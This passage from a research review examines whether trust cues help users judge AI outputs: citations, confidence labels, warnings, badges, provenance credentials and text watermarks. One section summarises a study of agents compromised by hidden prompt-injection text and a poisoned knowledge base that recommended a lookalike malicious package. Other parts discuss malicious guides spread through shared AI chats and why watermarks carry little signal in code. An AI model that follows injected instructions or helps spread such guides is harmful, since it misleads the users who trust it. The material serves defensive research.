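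Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested whether certification or a mathematical proof of correctness matters to ordinary users. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it to let an online bank's adviser invest. Each person was given one of four advisers: an AI called FinBot with no information about its quality, FinBot with a certificate from TÜV (a German inspection body best known for checking cars), FinBot with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, or a certified human adviser called Holger Müller.

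| Adviser | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, proven | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The three versions of FinBot did not differ significantly in either trust or investment. The paper's subtitle poses the question of whether verification is irrelevant to trust "yet decisive for investment behavior", and the results don't support the second part. A €15,000 gap between medians is weak evidence of an effect because individual investments varied widely and clustered at round numbers such as €50,000 and €80,000. A test based on ranks found no significant difference either. The experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect. With about 130 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference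 between two averages only if that difference was about €11,000 or more.

The proof did make people feel they understood FinBot better. Those who saw it rated their grasp of how FinBot worked and its limits at 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for people given no information about its quality. Tausch and colleagues did not test whether the participants really understood it better, and had not explained formal verification at length.

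The participants then learned how the investment had done over five years. Half were told that it had gained 10% a year and half that it had lost 3% a year, and both explanations mentioned market conditions as well as the adviser's strategy. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss. The result affected trust far more than a mathematical proof did, even though one result in one market is weak evidence of an adviser's skill.

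Several things may explain why the certificate and the proof had so little effect. The money was imaginary, few people know what formal verification is, and the description of the certified FinBot warned that certification did not ensure that it worked correctly. But Tausch and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2024 experiment by Wischnewski and others, in which labels certifying an AI did not raise trust.

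Research on seals for shopping websites is more mixed, and some studies found that seals increased trust. Tausch and colleagues mention a "trust tipping point" as one possible explanation, where a seal may raise trust in a website that looks doubtful but add nothing to one that people already trust. If so, seals benefit the operators of doubtful sites most, which would help explain why the TRUSTe seal attracted more than its share of bad sites.

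People can also misunderstand what a seal certifies. In another experiment that Tausch and colleagues describe, a seal certified an online shop's business and security practices, but shoppers who saw it expected better products.

### What trust ratings say about behaviour

People's trust ratings are only partly related to their actions. In the robo-advisor experiment, trust had a correlation of 0.46 with the amount invested, so it accounted for about 21% of the variation, close to the 18% in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. A cue could therefore raise trust without making people more obedient.

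Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, seem to have found greater trust in an AI without a clear change in behaviour. They entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, another participant or nobody. They rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and found its advice more convincing. But they pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and the differences between these pledges were not statistically significant.

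The null result deserves weight because the study used real money and randomised the comparison. Maier and colleagues also calculated that the observed donations were about five times as likely if the AI and human advisers had the same effect as under the alternative they tested. The evidence that ChatGPT had no effect compared with no advice was weaker, with a ratio of a little over two to one.

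However, the experiment doesn't show that people ignored the adviser they trusted more. When advisers suggested an amount, it averaged £36.70 from ChatGPT and £35.90 from the humans. Participants who followed these suggestions exactly would therefore have donated nearly the same amount in both groups. To measure obedience, researchers would need to randomise the suggested amount and see how closely people followed it.

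ChatGPT also endorsed the participant's existing plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People may have liked ChatGPT partly because it agreed with them, and advice that agrees with a plan gives people no reason to change it. ChatGPT wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and shared more facts, so the higher ratings were not simply a response to the label "AI".

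Other experiments on who gives the advice have had mixed results. Maier and colleagues cite one by Leib and others in which advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest whether it came from a person or an AI. In another, by Babin and Chauhan, human advice made people more generous in economic games than AI advice did. The source may therefore matter for some decisions and not others, and a general trust rating is unlikely to predict which.

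### An experiment on the web address

None of these studies randomly varied the logo or web address around an identical AI-issued instruction and counted how many people carried it out. That experiment is needed to find out whether the address helped persuade the victims of malicious guides on claude.ai and chatgpt.com.

A study could combine two kinds of web address with two kinds of instruction. Researchers would recruit people to test how clear some software guides are, so that participants wouldn't be looking for a trick. Each participant would open one AI-written guide on a virtual computer, which can't affect their own machine. The browser would show either a real AI company's address or an unfamiliar, neutral one, on an otherwise identical page. Half of the guides would contain a safe command and half a harmful one, such as a command that fetches a program from an unrelated website.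 With two more groups, researchers could keep the address the same and vary only the logo.

The virtual computer would record each command without running it. The browser would only simulate the company's address, so the researchers would not have to publish anything dangerous on a real website. Participants would still need something to lose, since people in the bank study by Schechter and colleagues were more careless when they were playing a role. Each participant could have a bonus payment in a pretend wallet that the harmful command appears to empty. Afterwards, the researchers would explain the deception and pay everyone in full.

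The number of participants needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who follow the instruction in the two groups. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the company's address raised compliance with harmful instructions from 20% to 30%, each group would need about 290 people, or 1,160 across the four groups.

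The safe instructions make it possible to calculate discrimination and the criterion. The results might look like this:

| Invented data | Neutral address | AI company's address |
|---|---|---|
| Safe instructions followed | 60% | 70% |
| Harmful instructions followed | 20% | 30% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Criterion, c | 0.29 | 0.00 |

In this case, people would be about as good at telling safe instructions from harmful ones at either address, but more willing to follow both kinds at the company's address. A study would need more people to show that the address affects compliance with harmful instructions more than with safe ones. For example, if compliance with safe instructions stayed at 60% while compliance with harmful ones rose from 20% to 30%, each group would need about 670 people.

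A rise in compliance would not make the participants unreasonable. In the experiment, the address appears equally often with safe and harmful instructions, so it doesn't help participants tell them apart, but they have learned how far to trust an address by using the web. The experiment would measure how much weight they give the address, but not whether that weight is justified.

Participants should rate their trust only after deciding whether to run the command, because asking earlier could make them suspicious. The researchers should also ask them which website the guide was on. If the address made no difference to compliance, the answers would help show whether people missed it or noticed it but didn't care.

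## Do citations, warnings and disclaimers help people judge what an AI tells them?

A citation or warning can provide information about a particular answer, whereas a logo looks the same whether the answer is good or bad. Users can check the answer against its source or look more closely at the part the warning flags. Both features depend on users doing this, and most don't. A citation that nobody opens makes the answer look reliable whether or not it is, much as a logo does.

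### Citations that few people open

In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10 (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Each citation was a number that showed its web address only when someone moved the mouse over it. Of the 197 people who had citations, 110 got addresses that a Google search had found for the answer. The other 87 got addresses from other participants' questions.

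Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for age, education, politics and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues found that answers with valid citations scored 0.39 points higher on trust than answers with none, and that answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with valid ones.

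That puts random citations only about 0.13 points above no citations. According to the paper's summary, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the paper reports no test of that difference across all the answers. The group sizes imply a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The only direct comparison is limited to answers whose random citations people had checked, which averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers with no citations. That difference was not significant. The study therefore shows that citations raised trust overall, but not that random citations did.

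Even the gap between valid and random citations is puzzling, because the two look identical until somebody moves the mouse over them. People did that for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.77%). Checking could explain the whole gap only if people had rated the checked answers with random citations almost three points lower than the rest, but those answers scored less than one point below the average for answers with citations. People who had checked a random citation also didn't trust later answers any less.

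Chance may explain part of the gap. The analysis treats 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. If two ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the true standard errors would be nearly twice those reported. The effect of citations in general would still be significant, but the difference between valid and random ones would not.

People had less trust in the answers they checked than in those they didn't. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Doubt may have led people to check, or seeing an odd-looking address when they checked may have caused the doubt. Some checks may also have been accidental, since moving the mouse over a citation number counted as a check.

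*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 4,927 Americans. Participants read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, taken from Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results. They trusted the answers more when they included reference links, and it made no difference whether the links were "valid" or "invalid".

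Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are broken or invented. But in the version with invalid references, they replaced only one reference per answer, and only for seven of the nine questions. For the other two, Google's original references were already invented, so even the "valid" version contained bad links. The experiment shows that one bad reference does little to reduce trust, but not how people would react to an answer whose references were all bad.

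Outside experiments, people check even less. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 Americans in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to AI Overviews. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, found the highest rates for ChatGPT, where people hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time. Satisfaction remained high even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

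People often have good reason not to check an AI's sources. Someone who wants to know when a film came out gains little from opening the cited page, as one would expect from Herley's argument about security advice. But people who get used to not checking on harmless questions may also not check before running a terminal command.

### Sources that improved decisions

None of these studies compared people's trust in right and wrong answers, so the extra trust could have been justified. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 Americans eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered every question, and half of its answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both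 or neither. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discrimination, d′ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Criterion, c | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |

The percentages come from the paper, and the last two rows are calculated from them with the signal detection formulas. Discrimination starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that people usually get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.

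When there was no explanation, adding sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which a logo can't do. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, so anyone who judges a guide by how clearly it explains each step may be misled.

People given sources but no explanations answered 52.6% of the questions correctly, a modest improvement on the 44.5% for people given neither, and only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Of the 308 people given sources but no explanations, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. This difference may exaggerate the benefit of opening a source, because people chose whether to do it and the more careful ones may have been more likely to.

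Sources also acted partly as an incidental cue. Even when Theta was wrong, they raised people's confidence in their final decision from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. In written comments, 29 people said they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources. This couldn't help them, since Theta's right and wrong answers were equally likely to have links.

### A link is not the same as support

A citation is good evidence for an instruction only if the link works, the page is about the right subject and contains the claim, and the claim is correct. The random citations in the study by Ding and colleagues led to pages about other subjects. Theta's wrong answers had working links to relevant pages, but those pages often contradicted the answers.

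A cited page that contains the claim may not be independent evidence for it. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four popular generative search engines, all four cited pages written by AI. A user who follows such a link may find the same mistake in text from another model.

Whether a linked source actually supports the text is especially important for commands. The fake Homebrew guide on claude.ai differed from the official one only in its command. Its author could easily have added a working link to Homebrew's real website, and most of the guide would have matched the linked page. A reader would have found the problem only by comparing the two commands.

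Many AI answers sound as though they have a source but don't offer a link. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin searched 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations for language that invokes research, experts, reports or other authorities. Among the answers that made a checkable claim and got a relevant reply, 31.9% contained such language and only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. Whether an answer contained such language was almost unrelated to whether it contained an address, with a correlation of 0.03.

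The real ratio is probably lower than 24 to 1. In a small manual check, only about two-thirds of the phrases the software flagged invoked an authority, which would reduce the ratio to about 16 to 1. Users may also have seen links that the records don't contain, because the exports from ChatGPT and Gemini had no separate field for sources.

Biswas and Lin also found that after an answer with a web address, the ratio of users who asked for support to users who carried on was 1.73 times as high as after other answers. The ratio of users who disputed the answer to users who carried on was 1.86 times as high. Authority language had weaker associations in the same direction.

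Something other than the links themselves may explain why people seem more suspicious of answers that contain them. A user who already doubts the chatbot may ask for a source, get a link and go on arguing, in which case the doubt caused the link. A controversial subject could make both links and arguments more likely. Answers with links often have other features, such as disclaimers, and the analysis considered one feature at a time. Some conversations are also far more argumentative than others. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned 70% or more of the answers.

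The records miss checks made outside the chat, so they are also a poor guide to whether citations work. Someone who opened a link, found that it supported the answer and moved on would be recorded as accepting the answer without checking it.

### Labels that show how sure the AI is

An assistant can also tell users how confident it is, so that they know which answers to check. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions contained an error. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

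Some screenshots included a label, a percentage or a sentence expressing high or low confidence. The researchers chose the level at random, regardless of whether the answer was right. People still rated high-confidence answers as slightly more accurate, at an average of 3.77 out of 5 compared with 3.62 for low-confidence answers. Right answers also averaged about 3.77, and wrong ones about 3.62. The stated confidence therefore affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, though neither had much effect.

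No type of indicator, including icons representing sources, significantly changed trust or perceived accuracy compared with no indicator. The small differences in trust between types disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, but someone who takes a wrong dose doesn't get that correction beforehand.

A real confidence label would be more useful than these if high confidence usually went with right answers and users understood the label. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, who had different ideas of what a percentage meant: the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or how much of it came from the source. The feature was designed to guide checking, but one person thought high confidence meant that the AI had already verified the answer: "So I wouldn't need to do that."

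Li and Aral tested coloured highlighting, with green for statements that Google could match to similar content online and orange for statements that it couldn't match or that other content contradicted. They report in their abstract that highlighting lowered trust whether the AI's confidence was high or low, but nobody saw an answer with only green highlighting. The experiment also measured trust in the whole answer, so it can't show whether people became more doubtful of the sentences that deserved doubt. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones. At least part of that effect was what signal detection theory calls a stricter criterion, meaning that people became less willing to accept any answer, right or wrong.

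### Warnings about a compromised agent

The most detailed test of warnings involved AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had 303 people each work through three of nine tasks with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, hidden text in a job applicant's CV made the agent overrate that applicant. In another, hidden text made it report a dangerously high depression score for a patient who wasn't severely depressed. In the task closest to the malicious installation guides, programmers asked how to add a software package, and a false document in the agent's knowledge base led it to recommend a malicious package whose name resembled a real one's.

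Each person had one of three kinds of warning: a disclaimer at the start, an icon and short reminder beside every reply, or an alert that appeared when the agent produced something suspicious. The alert stopped people's work until they acknowledged it.

| | Disclaimer at the start | Reminder with every reply | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed something unusual | 8.6% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
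| Group size, according to the method | 101 | 103 | 99 |
| Group size, according to the results | 183 | 60 | 60 |

Correct descriptions of the attack rose from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the alert. Only 24% of people confirmed that they had noticed the disclaimer. Even when the alert interrupted people, they still missed three-quarters of the attacks.

The two sets of group sizes can't both be right. If the sizes in the results are correct, the groups were not balanced as the method describes, and people in the disclaimer group may have differed from the others in ways that affected what they noticed. With only 60 people in each of the other two groups, the difference between 20.0% and 25.0% could easily be due to chance. The percentages also seem to be shares of tasks rather than people, since another table lists 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack.

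Some p-values also differ between the text and the tables. For example, people who noticed an attack had described themselves beforehand as more vigilant, a difference that is significant in the text (p = 0.045) but not in the table (p = 0.054).

A more basic problem is that every task contained an attack. Li and colleagues asked whether people had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" and counted "unsure" as noticing. An alert might make people say yes more often even when the agent is working properly, and ruling this out would have required some tasks without an attack. Suppose that in such tasks 3% of people with the disclaimer and about 12% of people with the alert would have reported something unusual. Both groups would then be equally good at telling attacks from normal behavior (a d′ of about 0.5), and the alert would only have made people more suspicious in general.

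The rise in correct descriptions suggests that the alert did more than make people suspicious, because people can be suspicious without knowing how an attack works. But the alert may have drawn their attention to the right part of the output. In real use, a detector would also miss some attacks and interrupt people over harmless output, which could teach them to dismiss its alerts.

How much the alert helped depended on the task. For cover letters, the share of people who noticed something rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert, and for web searches from 9.8% to 50%. For travel bookings it rose only from 7.9% to 15%, and for email from 9.3% to 15%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. An odd spelling in a cover letter is easy to see once you look, but finding an inflated taxi fare requires knowing the real one. An encoded terminal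 command is even harder to check by eye, so an alert that only told users to review it would probably help few people.

Technical expertise didn't protect people either. With the disclaimer, the technical professionals noticed none of the malicious package recommendations, while other users noticed 8.1%. The numbers are small, but the professionals also did slightly worse overall with all three kinds of warning. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focus on the quality of the agent's work and assume the agent is honest.

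### Warnings that reassure people

Many of the people who missed the attacks said they trusted AI more afterwards, especially if they had seen the reminders or alerts. One IT professional said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These users took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them, so they felt less need to be careful.

The comments show that some people do think this way, but the experiment had no group without a warning, so it doesn't show how much trust the warnings added. People who missed the attacks had just watched an agent apparently do its job well, which might have raised their trust even without a warning.

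Other studies contain hints of the same reaction. Li and Aral gave some participants an explanation of AI Overviews' strengths and limitations, adapted from Google's own. It had no effect on average, but people who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading it. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues saw a low-confidence label as a sign that the company was at least trying to be open.

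In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026), a school student, surveyed 52 people about short passages of advice. One respondent said a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Moving the disclaimer or putting it in bold made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. But they gave nearly the same rating when there was no disclaimer (3.12 out of 5) as when there was a bold one (3.40), so the question can't have measured the disclaimer's influence very well, and the survey is weak evidence about how well disclaimers work.

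A standing disclaimer, like the notice on every Claude artifact, gives users no reason to trust one answer more than another. It is still reasonable to think better of a company that admits its product's faults.

Alerts that appear only on suspicious output create a different risk, because users may take the absence of an alert to mean the output is safe. Some readers of the browser help file in Jackson and colleagues' study made the same inference about phishing warnings. How reasonable the inference is depends on how many harmful instructions the detector catches, which users can't tell from seeing an instruction without a warning. Suppose 50 of 1,000 instructions are harmful and the detector never flags a safe one. If it catches 45 of the harmful ones, only 5 of the remaining 955 instructions are harmful, or about 0.5%. If it catches 10, then 40 of the remaining 990 are harmful, or about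 4%, which is hardly better than the 5% without a detector.

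## Do verification badges and content provenance labels work better?

A verification badge or provenance label shows that somebody has checked a particular fact, such as who owns an account or which program made a picture, so it is more informative than a disclaimer that appears on every answer. But that fact may not be the one the reader needs, and the label can disappear when someone copies the content.

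### Account badges before and after Twitter sold them

Twitter began verifying accounts in 2009 to stop people from impersonating celebrities and organisations. To get a blue check mark, an account had to be active, notable and authentic, and its owner proved authenticity with evidence such as a photo of a driving licence. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter began selling the check mark for $8 a month. According to *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), buyers needed a confirmed phone number and an account at least 90 days old. The rules forbade impersonation, but buyers no longer had to prove who they were.

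Somebody soon got a check mark for a fake account of the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account, and by then Eli Lilly's market value had fallen by billions of dollars. Xiao and colleagues don't claim that the tweet caused the fall.

In a January 2023 survey of 299 Americans, 57% thought that Twitter required payment for a blue check mark and 52% thought that it still confirmed the owner's identity, so at least 8% believed both. Some of the confusion was reasonable, because accounts that Twitter had verified under the old rules still had the same blue mark. Twitter had also added gold marks for businesses and grey ones for governments, but 80% of respondents didn't know what gold meant and 87% didn't know what grey meant.

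The paper's summary suggests that older people and those less familiar with technology may be more likely to misunderstand the check mark. The evidence is very weak, because both correlations were about 0.03 and neither was statistically significant.

Most people understood what a badge is for. When Xiao and colleagues asked what "verified" meant in general, 61% wrote that the account holder was who they claimed to be, and only 7% mentioned credibility or accuracy. Two earlier experiments they cite found that a badge did not make a tweet significantly more believable. The main problem was that Twitter had stopped checking identity and about half of the respondents hadn't realised.

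Xiao and colleagues also followed 2.85 million accounts through the change. Accounts that promoted cryptocurrencies were disproportionately likely to gain a check mark, and the researchers took this as a sign that people were exploiting the confusion. But accounts that praised Musk were also more likely to gain one, so some of the cryptocurrency accounts may simply have belonged to his admirers.

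### Sender logos and AI directories

Email has a stricter kind of badge, called BIMI (Brand Indicators for Message Identification), which puts a company's logo beside its messages. The company must first set up DMARC, a system that lets mail services reject messages that falsely use its domain. It then publishes the logo's location in the domain's public records. To also get a blue tick in Gmail, the company must have a certificate authority confirm its legal identity and its registered trademark in the logo.

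An impostor can't easily meet those conditions, but the system has had gaps. In 2023 scammers got Gmail to display a fake UPS email with the company's logo and a blue tick, and Google then tightened its requirements. Even when the checks work, they confirm which domain sent a message, not who wrote it. For example, scammers have sent false bills through PayPal's invoicing system. PayPal sent those emails, but the scammers wrote the notes inside them, much as strangers wrote the guides on claude.ai.

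Directories of AI tools check publishers too. When OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024, people who wanted to list a custom GPT had to verify either their name or a website they controlled. GPTs shared only by link did not appear in the store. "Plus 5.6", the custom GPT with the false outage notice, got visitors from search ads, so it didn't need a listing.

The official registry for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools, has a similar check. Publishers must prove that they control the domain or GitHub account in a tool's name, which makes it harder to pass a tool off as another company's. The registry leaves safety checks to others.

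### How a content credential works

A content credential is a signed record of where a file came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which grew out of projects by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Camera makers, photo editors and AI companies use it. If someone asks Claude for a chart as an image file, the process works roughly like this:

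1. The software writes statements about the file, such as that Claude made it.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, and adds it to the statements. The resulting record is called a manifest.
3. Anthropic signs the manifest with a private key and attaches a certificate that links the key to the company.
4. The software stores the manifest in the file's metadata, the hidden information that travels with a file.
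5. If someone later crops the chart in a program that supports C2PA, that program adds its own signed manifest, which refers to the first.
6. A viewer's program recalculates the hash and checks the signatures and certificates. It can then display an icon that opens a history of the file.

Altering the file without updating the record causes a mismatch at the last step, but anyone can remove the record altogether. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip it out, often by accident. The viewer then sees a picture with no sign that it ever had a credential.

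As with extended validation certificates, a missing credential is almost no evidence of a fake as long as few genuine files have one. It would be a serious warning only if nearly all genuine files had one.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed the security of the C2PA standard, partly with formal methods, and concluded that its specifications don't achieve their stated goals. They call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

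### Do people read a verified origin as a sign of truth?

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that a valid credential can document how someone made a picture but not whether the event in it happened. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) tested whether people distinguish the two. They showed 595 people in the United States and Britain an imitation Twitter feed with seven images and two videos. One image was a real photo of a meteor passing a volcano, which people had shared online with the false claim that the meteor fell into it.

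Participants rated how far they agreed with a claim about each post, from 1 to 5. They then saw the same posts with C2PA-style records and rated their agreement again. In about half of the feeds, every record was normal. In the others, some records were marked "incomplete" (somebody had edited the file without updating the record) or "invalid" (somebody had tampered with the record).

| Average change in agreement | True claims | False claims |
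|---|---|---|
| Normal record, all records normal | +0.02 | −0.35 |
| Normal record, some others faulty | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete record | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid record | −1.24 | −0.57 |

Normal provenance records made people more doubtful of false claims but not of true ones. The benefit came mainly from composite pictures, for which the record showed the original images. The originals are direct evidence about the picture, which a badge with the creator's name would not provide.

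Faulty records reduced agreement with true claims much more. Each row of the table covers different posts, but Feng and colleagues also compared people who saw the same post with different records. Marking the record incomplete instead of normal lowered agreement with a true claim by 0.43 points for one genuine news picture, and marking it invalid lowered agreement by 1.16 for another. People were treating a fault in the record as a fault in the picture. One participant suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source", although a record can be incomplete just because someone used a program that doesn't support C2PA. Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the labels at 4.11 out of 5.

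There is weaker evidence of the opposite mistake, in which a clean record makes a false claim more believable. On unedited entertainment posts, agreement with the claims rose by 0.21 points after people saw the records, but their ratings were no more accurate on average, as would happen if the records made true and false claims equally more believable. However, everyone first rated the posts without seeing the records, so second thoughts may explain some of the change. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) also warns that viewers can mistake a credible record for proof that the content is true, and that the label's wording and placement affect this.

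Every post in the second round had a record, so the study can't show what happens to posts without one. One hint is that people trusted posts with normal records 0.08 points more in feeds that also had faulty records. In a 2020 experiment, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines, and people then rated the false headlines without warnings as slightly more accurate. Labels on some AI-written guides could similarly make the unlabelled ones look as though a person had written or checked them.

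Research on labels that only disclose the use of AI is inconsistent. In earlier work reviewed in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labels on headlines reduced trust even when the headlines were true, because readers assumed AI had written the whole text. But a similar study by Li and Yang found no significant effect on credibility, perceived accuracy or willingness to share. The evidence on engagement is also mixed. One study in the same review found that labels made no difference, while Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports a Cambridge researcher's view that engagement drops significantly once people know AI was involved.

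*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) proposes showing how much of a text has a traceable source, instead of just labelling it as AI-made. It acknowledges that this would favour well-documented subjects over oral histories and languages with few written sources. The measure might also make the fake Homebrew guide look well sourced, since most of it matched the official instructions.

### Watermarks in text

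Text in a chat has no file to hold a credential, so AI companies use watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, one of a family of methods that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

When a language model picks its next word, it gives each candidate a probability, p. In Aaronson's method, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to calculate a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. The software then picks the candidate with the highest value of

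r^(1/p)

Each candidate still wins with probability p, so readers notice nothing. But the winning words tend to have high values of r. Someone with the key can recalculate r for every word in a text and take the average, which is about 0.5 if the text has no watermark.

If every word were a choice between two equally likely candidates, the average r would be about 0.67, and 48 words would be enough to put it four standard errors above 0.5. But if only one word is possible, it is chosen whatever its r, so it adds no evidence. If only one word in ten involved a real choice, and the checker couldn't tell which, reaching the same confidence would take about 4,800 words.

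Installation guides are hard to watermark. Anthropic notes that factual passages carry less of a watermark than other text, and that code carries very little because most code has to be exact. If Moonlock is right that criminals got Claude to repeat prepared text word for word, Claude had almost no choice of words, so their guides might have had almost no watermark even if watermarking had been in use at the time.

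Genuine text can also have a watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy up a press release could leave an AI signature in it. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves few traces, but that Claude's translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. A real Apple support page that Claude translated could therefore have a stronger watermark than a fake one that Claude only repeated.

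Unlike a credential, a watermark survives copying and pasting, and it may survive some editing. But ordinary readers can't check for a watermark yet. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, detection is open only to approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses. Anyone can use a free tool to check a file for a Claude credential.

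### What the labels would show on a malicious guide

Several of these labels could be completely accurate and still not help someone reading the guide signed "Apple Support" on claude.ai.

| Label | What it could accurately show | What the reader still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Paid account badge | The account holder paid and has a phone number | Who the account holder is |
| Badge with an identity check | The account holder's real name | Whether the steps are safe |
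| Verified logo on an email linking to the guide | The email came from Anthropic's domain | Who wrote the guide |
| Content credential on an attached image | Claude made or processed the image | Who asked for it, and why |
| Text watermark | Claude was probably involved | Who steered Claude, and whether it only repeated their text |

A "Generated by Claude" label would be true of practically every shared Claude chat, harmless or harmful, so it would barely help readers tell them apart (its likelihood ratio would be about 1). It could even do harm, since the attackers were relying on readers' trust in Claude.

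Readers need to distinguish a text's origin from its endorsement. Its origin is who or what produced it, which in a shared chat includes both the model that wrote the words and the person who steered it. Endorsement means that a named person or organisation takes responsibility for the text. An organisation can endorse text it didn't produce. Apple, for example, could check and adopt a guide that a volunteer had written with Claude. Anthropic would never endorse many of the things that people get Claude to write, even though its own model produced them.

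An identity check like Twitter's old one would have been the most useful of these measures, because the attacker could not have proved that the account belonged to Apple. But Xiao and colleagues point out that verification offers no protection when someone takes over a verified account, as attackers did with a children's charity's Google Ads account. A check mark beside an unfamiliar person's real name might also make a guide look better than it is.

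### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems must tell people when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks in the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate. Systems that were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that AI was used. The same applies to anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

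The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how to comply. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed the voluntary code by the end of July. Most files need both signed metadata and a watermark, but text in a chat or on a website needs only a watermark, and none if it is shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words). The code encourages companies to record the name of the AI system and its provider, but not the user's name. By 2 February 2027, companies must make their watermark detectors work together, so that people don't have to try each one in turn.

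According to the code, its visible labels are "not aimed at providing individuals with information about the trustworthiness of the content". Naming users in the marks would expose anyone who used AI to write something private or politically risky, which is a good reason to leave names out. Anthropic says its watermark can't be traced to a person, organisation or chat.

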